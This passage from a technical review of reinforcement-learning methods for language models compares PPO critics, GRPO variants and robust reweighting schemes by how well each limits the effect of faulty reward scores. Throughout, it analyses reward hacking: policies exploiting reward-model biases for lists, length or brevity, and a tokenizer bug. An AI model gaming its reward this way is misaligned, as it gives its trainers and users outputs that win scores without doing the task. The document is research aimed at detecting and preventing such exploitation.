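A critic can speed up the damage from systematic reward errors because it assigns credit to the token that earns the reward, whether or not the reward is deserved. Suppose half of the policy's responses are bulleted lists, which the reward model overrates by half a point, and lists are no better than prose. Before the first token, the critic's prediction includes an average bonus of 0.25. Once the policy writes a bullet, the prediction rises by another 0.25. At λ = 0, the bullet gets an advantage of +0.25 and the words after it get none of the bonus. A group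 method would give the same credit to every token in the list.

*Le Critique* shows that at λ = 1, a poorly trained critic makes the policy gradient noisier but does not bias it, and that a perfectly fitted critic causes no bias at lower values of λ either. Both results concern the gradient of the observed reward. At λ = 1, the critic's predictions serve only as a baseline for that reward, so even a critic that knew the true reward could not stop the policy from learning to write lists.

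### Errors the critic adds

Real critics fall short of this ideal. A common measure of their fit is explained variance,

1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R),

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant and negative for anything worse than a constant. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, prove that a critic makes advantages noisier than the average score would whenever its explained variance is negative. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps. During that time the gradients were unusually large and the success rate was unstable. In another game, adding noise to a trained critic's predictions lowered performance, and more noise lowered it further.

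Explained variance measures how well a critic predicts the observed reward, R, so it does not show whether the critic guards against bad rewards. A critic that has learned a reward model's bonus for length will score higher than one that ignores the bonus. Explained variance can also approach 1 while training remains unstable, as happened when Qi and colleagues trained a critic on targets that included its own earlier predictions and measured explained variance against those targets.

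A critic also lags behind the policy. If the policy's average reward on a prompt rises from 0.5 to 0.7 before the critic catches up, advantages on that prompt are 0.2 too high on average. A group baseline uses responses from the current policy, so it doesn't lag. Long reasoning also makes the final reward harder for a critic to predict. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* points out that a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first, so a partial response doesn't predict the reward well.

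At λ = 1 these faults only add noise, but at lower values they bias the update, and larger batches don't remove a bias. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measure how well an update's direction matches the exact policy gradient, using the cosine of the angle between them. For a batch of B responses, its expected value is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B),

where ν measures the noise and c is the best match that any batch size can reach. Suppose a critic-based method has c = 0.6 and ν = 100, and a group method has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000. With 100 responses the critic is ahead, by 0.42 to 0.27. With 10,000 responses the group method is ahead, by 0.86 to 0.60. The two are equal at a batch of 620.

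Wei and colleagues found this pattern across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, but with 1,024 or more responses, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. For agents working in a terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with smaller batches, and the methods tied at 2,048. The exact gradient in the formula is again the gradient of the reward used in training, so if the scorer overrates lists, larger batches bring both methods closer to a gradient that favours lists.

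### A regularised critic for dialogue

In one experiment, a modified critic does seem to have protected a policy from a faulty reward model. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer phone calls on a user's behalf. The reward model had learned from 36,000 labelled dialogues. GPT-4o graded the trained policies on whether they completed the task, dealt with the details of the request and replied fluently and appropriately. The average of the three grades changed as follows:

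| Training step | GRPO | PPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.87 | 85.87 | 85.87 |
| 50 | 83.63 | 88.17 | 88.13 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 81.40 | 88.07 |
| 150 | 39.10 | 52.40 | 85.33 |
| 200 | 36.27 | 48.07 | 83.77 |
| End | 36.17 | 40.13 | 83.80 |

PPO's ordinary critic delayed the collapse by roughly 50 steps but did not prevent it. Responses grew much longer under both PPO and GRPO, and the reward model gave higher scores to longer responses. Under VRPO, response length hardly changed. VRPO still finished two points below the starting model, and its best score was no higher than PPO's at step 50, so its benefit was that it didn't depend on stopping training at the right step.

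VRPO changes the critic in two ways. First, it adds an information bottleneck, which makes the critic predict the reward from a compressed, noisy summary of the text and should discard irrelevant detail. Second, it passes the critic's internal features through a frozen language-model output layer to predict the next token, and adds two losses on those predictions. One loss penalises uncertainty, and the other penalises low probability for the reference token. Both apply only to tokens where the value is high.

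The language-model losses do not use the reward model's scores, so they give the critic independent information about which words are likely. This may keep the critic's features from fitting every quirk of the reward model, but it gives the critic no way to recognise a fluent reply that fails to do what the caller wanted.

Zhu and colleagues did not test the two changes separately on dialogue. They did so in mathematics, where the reward was agreement with the model's own majority answer to the test problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was:

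| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| GRPO | 40.3% |
| PPO with an ordinary critic | 39.5% |
| PPO with the bottleneck only | 38.5% |
| PPO with the language-model losses only | 39.3% |
| VRPO (both) | 42.4% |

Neither change alone improved on ordinary PPO. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the two reinforce each other, but most of VRPO's 2.9-point lead over PPO comes from two benchmarks with only 30 and 40 problems. These results are too weak to explain a 44-point difference on dialogue.

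The dialogue data are private, so nobody outside the project can yet repeat the experiment. To check GPT-4o, four of the company's annotators graded 1,110 samples for the third criterion, averaging 4.53 out of 5 against GPT-4o's 4.51. Similar averages do not show that people and GPT-4o agreed about individual dialogues, or that they would agree about the strange, overlong ones from a collapsed policy. The experiment also compares policies by training step rather than by KL divergence, so a policy that changed more slowly would look more robust.

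GRPO's earlier collapse may have little to do with the missing critic. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small errors in learned scores, and the dialogue experiment did not test Dr. GRPO or RLOO. In a further test with majority-vote labels, on separate training problems, a weaker 7-billion-parameter model averaged 22.4% before training. It fell to 14.4% with GRPO and 20.6% with PPO but rose to 23.7% with Dr. GRPO, which also has no critic. VRPO reached 25.1%.

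Two related methods, *DVPO* (2025) and *DFPO* (2026), have the critic predict a distribution of values instead of one number. DFPO outperformed PPO under noisy supervision. A distribution can show how uncertain a score is, but a critic trained on the observed rewards will also learn their systematic errors.

### Critics that see the answer or the rubric

Nobody needs the critic after training, so it can read information hidden from the policy. In Best Practice Critic Optimization, the method of Qi and colleagues, the critic can see the reference answer, a worked solution or the grading rubric. It then estimates

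V(sₜ, q) ≈ E[R | sₜ, q],

where q is the extra information. Because q is fixed for each prompt, it does not change the value that an ideal critic would predict. It only makes that value easier to learn.

Giving the critic the reference answer sped up training on about 40,000 mathematics problems and raised accuracy on a separate competition test. On the small set of 1,460 problems, the policy also learned faster, but its accuracy on the competition test began to fall sooner. With rubric-based rewards, giving the critic the rubric improved its score predictions but did not improve the policy.

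The reference answer and the rubric don't give the critic information independent of the scores, because the checker compares each response with that answer and the judge reads that rubric. If the reference answer is wrong, the checker and the critic share the mistake. If the judge gives credit for partly meeting a criterion, a critic that reads the rubric learns to predict that credit.

*Le Critique* tests other kinds of hidden information. In Sudoku the critic was given the completed grid, and in a task about predicting what programs do it was given the other three responses in the group with their rewards. These critics outperformed both ordinary critics and group baselines. All the runs used λ = 1, so the benefit came from less noise, not from a change in the policy's objective. The paper also notes that the leave-one-out mean in RLOO is itself a value estimate, computed from the other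 responses' observed rewards instead of learned.

### Using the critic as the reward

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a trained critic as the reward, a method called Reward-Free Policy Optimization. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with PPO and an answer checker, so the critic learned from 563,200 checked responses. They then froze the critic and continued training the policy, using the critic's prediction at the last token as the reward. The same critic also supplied the baseline.

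Given one right and one wrong response, the frozen critic scored the right one higher 96% of the time. But among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, it gave longer ones lower scores. It developed this systematic error even though it learned from a checker rather than from a biased reward model. In an early run that used the critic's raw score as the reward, the policy shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps, and accuracy on competition problems fell by 17 points.

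The final method subtracts a correction for length and converts the result to 1 or 0 with a fixed threshold. Li and colleagues set both the correction and the threshold using 512 checked responses. A policy trained this way for 300 steps averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for PPO with the checker. The starting policy already scored 40.0%, so the test had little room to show a difference. The reward at first accepted up to one percentage point more responses than the checker did, and this excess grew to about five points by step 300.

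The independent information here is the checker's verdicts, nearly all of which were made before the policy began training on the critic. After that, the reward and the baseline come from the same network, so the baseline cannot correct the reward. When Li and colleagues had the checker score a random half of the responses, the excess on the other half was only 2.6 points.

### Comparing training with and without a critic

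The same paper makes an unusually direct comparison between a learned critic and GRPO. Li and colleagues used the length-corrected score as the reward, without the threshold, and trained the policy once with the critic's baseline and once with GRPO's group advantages. The starting policy solved 21.2% of problems from the 2026 AIME competition.

| Advantages from | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Step after which over 90% of responses hit the length limit |
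|---|---|---|---|
| The frozen critic | 29.2% | 16.2% | 231 |
| The group | 28.3% | 15.8% | 150 |

Both policies exploited the same flaw and ended with lower scores than they started with. The group version learned faster and declined sooner, possibly because it divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges any remaining length bias. The critic was frozen, so the comparison doesn't test a critic that adapts during training. Each row is a single run on a benchmark of 30 problems, but the similar outcomes fit the theory that a baseline affects how fast a policy changes more than what it learns.

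Other comparisons are less informative about faulty rewards. The DeepSeek-R1 supplement reports that PPO did much worse than GRPO on mathematics at λ = 0.95 and almost as well at λ = 1. The comparison did not control for the KL penalty, which only PPO subtracted from the reward at every token. This may discourage long answers. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained all three methods on the same number puzzle, but the methods differed in how they handled the KL penalty and averaged the loss over tokens.

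Wei and colleagues gave PPO and the critic-free method the same policy objective and the same number of responses, but other differences remained. PPO's critic saw reference solutions or hidden tests, PPO scaled its advantages over the whole batch, and the group sizes differed. Pan and colleagues found that PPO scored much higher than GRPO on the game FrozenLake (61.1% against 23.4%) and about the same on mathematics (37.3% against 37.9%). In both papers the main rewards came from automatic checks, so the results are about efficiency, not resistance to reward-model errors.

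Qi and colleagues did use an imperfect scorer, a 4-billion-parameter model that applied a rubric. Their critic-based method learned faster than Dr. GRPO, which eventually caught up. But they measured success by the same scorer's ratings, so the results don't show whether either method improved the responses.

### What an independent estimate would need

One could give the critic a second judge's verdict on the finished response. *Le Critique* rules this out for a baseline because the verdict depends on the tokens whose advantages it would help set. Subtracting it would therefore change the objective, which might be desirable, but the verdict would then be part of the reward.

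The alternative is to train the critic on accurate labels while the policy still trains on the faulty scores. If the critic learned to predict the true reward, the advantage at token t would be

Aₜ = (advantage under the true reward) + λ^(T−t) e.

At λ = 1, every token would still receive the whole error, but at λ = 0.99, a bullet written 300 tokens before the end would receive only 5% of the unearned bonus for lists. The critic would then protect against errors that depend on early choices, but not against an unearned bonus for flattery in the last sentence.

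This may also be how VRPO works. If λ was below 1 and regularisation kept the critic from learning the length bonus, most tokens would have received little of that bonus. Zhu and colleagues do not list λ among their training settings. Checking whether the critic's predictions rose with response length would help test this explanation.

A critic of this kind needs accurate labels for responses like those the policy currently produces, and new labels as the policy changes. A trainer could also use these labels to correct the reward, which would reduce the error at the last tokens too.

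## Limiting the influence of unreliable scores

Several methods try to reduce the influence of unreliable scores on the update. Some change the reward before the trainer computes the group's mean and standard deviation, as the correction for known error rates does. Others change how the trainer computes those statistics. The rest rescale the computed advantages, as SignCert-PO does.

Suppose the trainer computes a group's advantages and then multiplies a suspicious response's advantage by a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. The other responses' advantages stay too low, because the suspicious response's high score has already raised the group mean. Without weights, this distortion cancels over many groups, but it no longer cancels when the weight depends on the response. A baseline b then contributes −b E[wS] to the expected update, where S is the gradient of the response's log-probability.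 Although S averages to zero, wS does not when w is small for one kind of response and 1 for the rest. Training therefore makes the clean responses less likely, which moves probability back towards the suspicious kind.

Suppose a share q of the policy's responses exploit an error and all get the same unearned bonus, while the true rewards are equal. If the trainer weights only the finished advantages, the fraction of the push towards the exploit that remains is

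w(1 − q) + q.

With w = 0.01 and large groups, the remaining push is:

| Share exploiting | Weight on the finished advantage only | Weight in the mean too, no division | Weight in the mean and standard deviation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 1.1% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 9.2% | 10.0% |

Applying the weights afterwards works only while the exploit is rare. The last column stays at √w because the exploit is the only source of variation in this example, so down-weighting it also shrinks the standard deviation. Dividing by that smaller standard deviation restores part of the push toward the exploit.

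### Two assessments of each response

Tian and colleagues designed STAR-GRPO to apply reliability before normalisation. It compares the training score with a second assessment of the same response, the anchor. With D for the training score minus the anchor, the trainer computes

z = (D − m) / s,  w = exp( −λ max(0, z − c) ),

where m and s describe the usual disagreement on trusted responses. In the full method, the threshold c comes from further trusted responses, so that at most a chosen share of clean responses, such as 5%, lose any weight. This guarantee requires new clean responses to resemble the trusted ones, which training can undermine.

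One of the experiments instead fixed m = 0, s = 0.1, c = 1.645 and λ = 2. With these values, a response with a training score of 0.70 keeps its full weight if its anchor is 0.55, but its weight falls to 0.07 if the anchor is 0.40. Only overrating lowers the weight, so a response that the training judge underrates keeps a weight of 1.

The trainer then fits a centre for each group and one scale for the whole batch, counting each response in proportion to its weight. The fit uses a pseudo-Huber loss, which grows with the square of small deviations but only linearly with large ones, so extreme scores pull less on the centre. A smooth function turns each response's distance from the centre into a number φᵢ between −1 and 1, and the advantage is

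Aᵢ = w̄ (wᵢ / ν) φᵢ,

where w̄ is the group's average weight and ν the root mean square of its weights. The factor w̄ carries the absolute reliability of the group. If all eight responses had a weight of 0.1, their relative weights would be the same as if all were fully reliable, and w̄ cuts the update to a tenth. The trainer skips groups with too little total weight. No advantage can exceed its response's weight in size.

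Tian and colleagues compare the designs on a group in which one response scores higher than the rest, which tie. With eight responses and a reliability of 0.01 for the outlier, the advantages are:

| Method | Each clean response | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| GRPO, outlier's advantage weighted afterwards | −0.38 | +0.026 |
| Weighted mean and standard deviation | −0.038 | +0.26 |
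| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.0014 in size | at most 0.01 in size |

This is an algebraic comparison rather than an experiment, and it takes for granted that the trainer has identified the right response as unreliable.

### What the STAR-GRPO experiments found

The first experiment used a faulty connection between the policy and the reward model. The two models have different vocabularies, but the trainer passed the policy's token IDs straight to the reward model, which therefore scored different text from what the policy had written. Ordinary GRPO raised the faulty score from −1.9 to 9.6, and by step 235 the average response had reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. STAR-GRPO used the score of the correctly decoded text as its reward and used the disagreement between the two scores only to set the weights. The correct score rose from 3.12 to 4.90.

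Ordinary GRPO did even better when trained on the correct score, gaining 3.24 points against 1.78 for STAR-GRPO. Late in training, its responses averaged about 370 tokens, compared with 1,880 for STAR-GRPO. Each method was run only once, and the two averaged the loss over tokens differently, so the comparison does not show that STAR-GRPO's weights did harm. But training on the correct score was enough to prevent the exploit without those weights.

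The second experiment is a better test because both methods optimised the same imperfect reward. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with 16 responses each. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses against a rubric, and for STAR-GRPO, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied an anchor without seeing the rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then applied the rubrics of HealthBench-Hard as an independent judge. At the latest checkpoint with valid scores for both methods, the results were:

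| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.5640 | 0.5492 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.2706 | 0.3174 |
| Gap between the judges | 0.2935 | 0.2318 |
| Criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

With STAR-GRPO, the independent score was 17% higher and the training score was slightly lower, as expected if the policy exploited the training judge less. Most of the gap between the two scores remained. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from STAR-GRPO's design and how much from adding a second judge, because no run used the second judge in a simpler way, such as averaging the two judges' scores.

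The method requires one more scoring call per response. It can also discard useful groups. If the training judge scores every response to a prompt 0.3 higher than the anchor does, the error is the same for every response and would cancel anyway. But with this experiment's settings, each weight falls to 0.07, and the trainer skips the group because the 16 weights sum to about 1.1, below the minimum of 2.

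Tian and colleagues also prove that if an error adds the same amount to both assessments of a response, no test based on the difference between them can detect the error better than guessing. The test's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to at least 1. For example, if two language-model judges both overrated long answers by the same amount, those answers would keep their full weight. A companion theorem shows that with only one score per response, no calculation on the scores can distinguish accurate scoring from inflated scoring, because both could produce the same scores.

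### Medians and other robust baselines

A median baseline needs no second assessment. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) samples one extra response to make the group size odd. It then subtracts the median score from each score and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. The response with the median score gets an advantage of zero, so *MC-GRPO* leaves it out of the update.

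In the earlier example of eight responses, one overrated response raised the mean from 5.0 to 5.5, which gave two good responses negative advantages. The median, taken as the midpoint of the two middle scores, rises only from 5.0 to 5.3. With the median as the baseline, only one good response gets a negative advantage, but the overrated response lies 2.7 points above the baseline instead of 2.5.

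Dividing by the median absolute deviation makes this worse. It is 0.6, compared with a standard deviation of 1.07, so the overrated response's advantage is +4.5 rather than +2.3. If a bug had given the response 80 points, its advantage would be about +125, whereas under GRPO it could not exceed +2.65.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that a robust centre cannot solve this problem alone. Suppose one score grows without limit, the centre stays put, and all advantages share a denominator. If the denominator stays bounded, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. If the denominator grows fast enough to prevent that, the advantages of all the other responses shrink to zero. Their method, RoVR-GSPO, therefore also bounds each distance u from the centre before normalising it:

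χ(u) = u / √( 1 + (u/κ)² ).

Small distances barely change, and no transformed distance exceeds κ in size. With κ = 1, a distance of 0.1 stays at 0.10, while distances of 2.7 and 74.7 become 0.94 and 1.00. A larger κ preserves more of the real differences but also lets errors have a larger effect.

The paper reports that its method outperforms GSPO, a relative of GRPO, on mathematics, summarisation and tool use, and is more resistant to artificially corrupted rewards. The method also makes the weights that limit the size of updates robust, so the gains can't be attributed to the reward repair alone. Bounding the influence of scores means that the advantage is no longer linear in them, so random errors may not average out.

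Kim's experiments concern small groups more than bad scorers. In them, an advantage has the wrong sign if it disagrees with the sign computed from 128 responses using the same rewards. An error in those rewards would affect both signs, so the measure only detects baselines that are noisy because the group is small. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, accuracy was:

| Responses in the update | GRPO | Median baseline |
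|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 84.6% |

The gain almost disappears with eight responses, where the extra sample added 7% to training time. With two, the method generates 50% more responses than GRPO, which may explain some of the gain.

Right-or-wrong rewards need a different scale from the median absolute deviation. In a group of odd size, more than half of the scores equal the median, so that deviation is always zero and only the small constant remains in the formula's denominator.

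Robust baselines also rely on unusual scores being the wrong ones. A single correct answer among seven failures is also an outlier, but it may be the most useful response in the group. An exploit is no longer an outlier once it becomes common. In the earlier example with a bonus for a worthless feature, if 60% of responses exploit the error, the mean score is 1.1 and the median is 1.5. A correct response without the feature then falls 0.5 below a median baseline but only 0.1 below the mean.

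### Reweighting finished advantages

A reward model can estimate how uncertain its own scores are. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model, UARM, to predict several quantiles of each response's rating instead of one number. The median prediction is the score. Ratings held out from training determine how wide an interval must be to contain the true rating 90% of the time, and a wider interval means a less reliable score.

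The trainer converts each width into a noise variance sᵢ² and estimates how much of the group's variance is real:

V = max( 0, Var(R) − average of sᵢ² ) + a tiny constant.

The advantage is then

Aᵢ = [ V / (V + sᵢ²) ] · (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / √V.

The factor in square brackets is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one. When the scores in a group vary no more than the predicted noise, V and the advantages are almost zero. In principle, this stops GRPO from magnifying tiny errors in the scores of equally good responses.

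However, the formula seems to overestimate the noise. It divides the interval's full width by 1.645, which for a normal distribution gives twice the standard deviation and therefore four times the variance. V would then rise above the constant only if the variance of the true differences within a group were more than three times that of the noise.

UARM leaves the group mean unweighted, so an unreliable score can still distort the other responses' advantages, as with any weight applied after the mean is computed. In an example from the paper, a padded response scores 20.0, a good short one scores 8.0, and the mean of the four responses is 9.0. UARM shrinks the padded response's advantage to almost nothing, but the good response still has a negative advantage. Without the padded response, the mean would be 5.3, and the good response would be well above it.

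Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three sets of rated responses. On the half of each set with the narrowest intervals, its scores explained 54%, 79% and 98% of the variation in ratings, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best alternatives. These tests used fixed data, and Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work. The method requires numerical ratings and calibration data that resemble the policy's responses. If a reward model confidently overrates lists, the method would still give them narrow intervals and full weight.

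S-GRPO, from Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, assigns one weight to the whole group. The true reward here is sound reasoning, and a checker that sees only the final answer sometimes accepts a lucky guess or rejects a good attempt. The method treats these mistakes as independent flips with probability p. If the checker accepts a share r̄ of the responses, the estimated true share and the weight are

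t = (r̄ − p) / (1 − 2p),  w = (1 − 2p) √( t(1 − t) / (r̄(1 − r̄)) ),

with t confined to the range from 0 to 1. This weight minimises the expected squared difference between the weighted advantage and the true one. For groups of eight it comes to:

| Accepted responses | S-GRPO, p = 0.10 | S-GRPO, p = 0.15 | Dr. GRPO relative to GRPO, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
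| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

At p = 0.10, S-GRPO's weights are close to those that Dr. GRPO produces by dropping the standard deviation. At p = 0.15, S-GRPO ignores every group with only one accepted or only one rejected response. On a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, an accurate checker would accept exactly one response in 83% of the groups with mixed results, so S-GRPO would discard most of the signal on hard problems.

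Shen and colleagues trained three models on 8,500 mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.5% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

The gains over Dr. GRPO are 2.2 to 2.5 points. Each result from the paper's own runs averages the best three checkpoints, while the Dr. GRPO figures for the two larger models come from earlier work. The benchmarks score final answers, so they cannot show whether reasoning improved.

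In a further test, the trainer flipped rewards at random. With 10% of rewards flipped, GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO. With 20% flipped, GRPO made no meaningful progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept learning. GRPO's failure is surprising because J is still 0.6 at that flip rate, and the Python policies in *Rate or Fate?* improved even at J = 0.3. S-GRPO requires no extra scoring, but the best p differed between models, and nobody measured the actual error rate. S-GRPO's weight is never negative, so it cannot correct a reversed advantage.

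### Making one reward a condition for the others

When a pipeline combines several rewards, an easy one can displace the one that matters. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, address this before the trainer computes any group statistics. Their trust-anchored gating (TAG) makes one reward the anchor and pays the others only when a response satisfies it. With one auxiliary reward and equal weights,

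R = R_anchor (1 + R_aux) / 2.

If the anchor is correctness and the auxiliary reward is for brevity, a short incorrect answer scores 0, a long correct answer scores 0.5, and a short correct answer scores 1. Averaging the two rewards would give the short incorrect answer 0.5, the same as the long correct one.

Giving brevity a smaller weight doesn't reliably help GRPO. When no answer in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels that weight, as it did for the prediction bonus in ALFWorld. Li and colleagues prove that in a simple model with two yes-or-no rewards, treating both alike makes the policy converge on behaviour that favours the easier one. They also prove that TAG makes it favour the harder one instead, provided that the harder reward is the anchor and is sometimes achievable. The proofs follow the average update and ignore sampling noise.

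They tested TAG on mathematics with two auxiliary rewards. One paid for responses under 200 tokens, the other for negative final answers, although only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table gives the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts, for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
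|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Average of the two | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| TAG | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

When the rewards were averaged, both models learned to satisfy the brevity reward with a bare guess of about nine tokens. Dr. GRPO collapsed on the averaged reward too, so the division is not the only cause. Rewarding only responses that were both correct and short also failed, because short guesses were sometimes right and long correct solutions received no reward. TAG shortened responses by 33% and 44% relative to training on correctness alone, but lost 3 to 5 points.

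Li and colleagues choose the anchor by training a separate copy of the policy on each reward for 300 steps and picking the reward that moves the policy least. They reason that an exploit often consists of text the original policy almost never writes, so learning it requires a large move. In mathematics, the auxiliary rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, and the rule selected correctness in every setting. But small movement is weak evidence of a good reward, because a scorer that gave every response the same score would not move the policy at all and would become the anchor.

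A designer who already knows which reward matters can skip these trial runs. TAG's main risk is a faulty anchor. For example, if the correctness checker accepted every response, only the auxiliary reward would distinguish between them.

### How the repairs handle each kind of error

The comparison below follows from the formulas, since no experiment has tested all of these methods against the same errors.

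| Repair | Shared error | Random error | Exploitable error | Information beyond the training scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-GRPO | Cancels, but the trainer may weaken or skip the group | Reduces large overestimates | Helps if the second assessment lacks the same flaw | A second assessment of every response |
| UARM | Cancels | Reduces noise that the reward model predicts | Helps only if the exploit makes the reward model uncertain | Held-out ratings |
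| S-GRPO | Cancels, but the group's weight may change | Reduces the weight of lopsided groups | No protection | An assumed flip rate |
| TAG | Mostly harmless in an auxiliary reward, harmful in the anchor | Keeps auxiliary noise away from failed responses | Blocks auxiliary exploits by responses that fail the anchor | A choice of anchor |
| Median baseline | Cancels | Steadies the baseline but not the response's own score | No protection, and worse once most responses exploit | None |
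| Robust centre with bounded distances | Cancels | Limits large errors | Limits the size of the push but not its direction | None |

The two robust baselines and S-GRPO only reweight the same scores, so Tian and colleagues' theorem about single scores applies to them. They can make training steadier when errors are random or extreme, but they provide no evidence about whether a high score is deserved. S-GRPO can even favour exploits, because it gives the most weight to groups in which the checker accepts half of the responses, whether those responses are correct or exploit the checker.

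UARM uses outside ratings before training begins. These ratings help only while the policy's responses resemble the rated ones. TAG uses outside knowledge about which reward matters, but no new evidence about any particular response. STAR-GRPO obtains new evidence about particular responses throughout training, so it can respond to an exploit that appears late if the second scorer does not make the same mistake.
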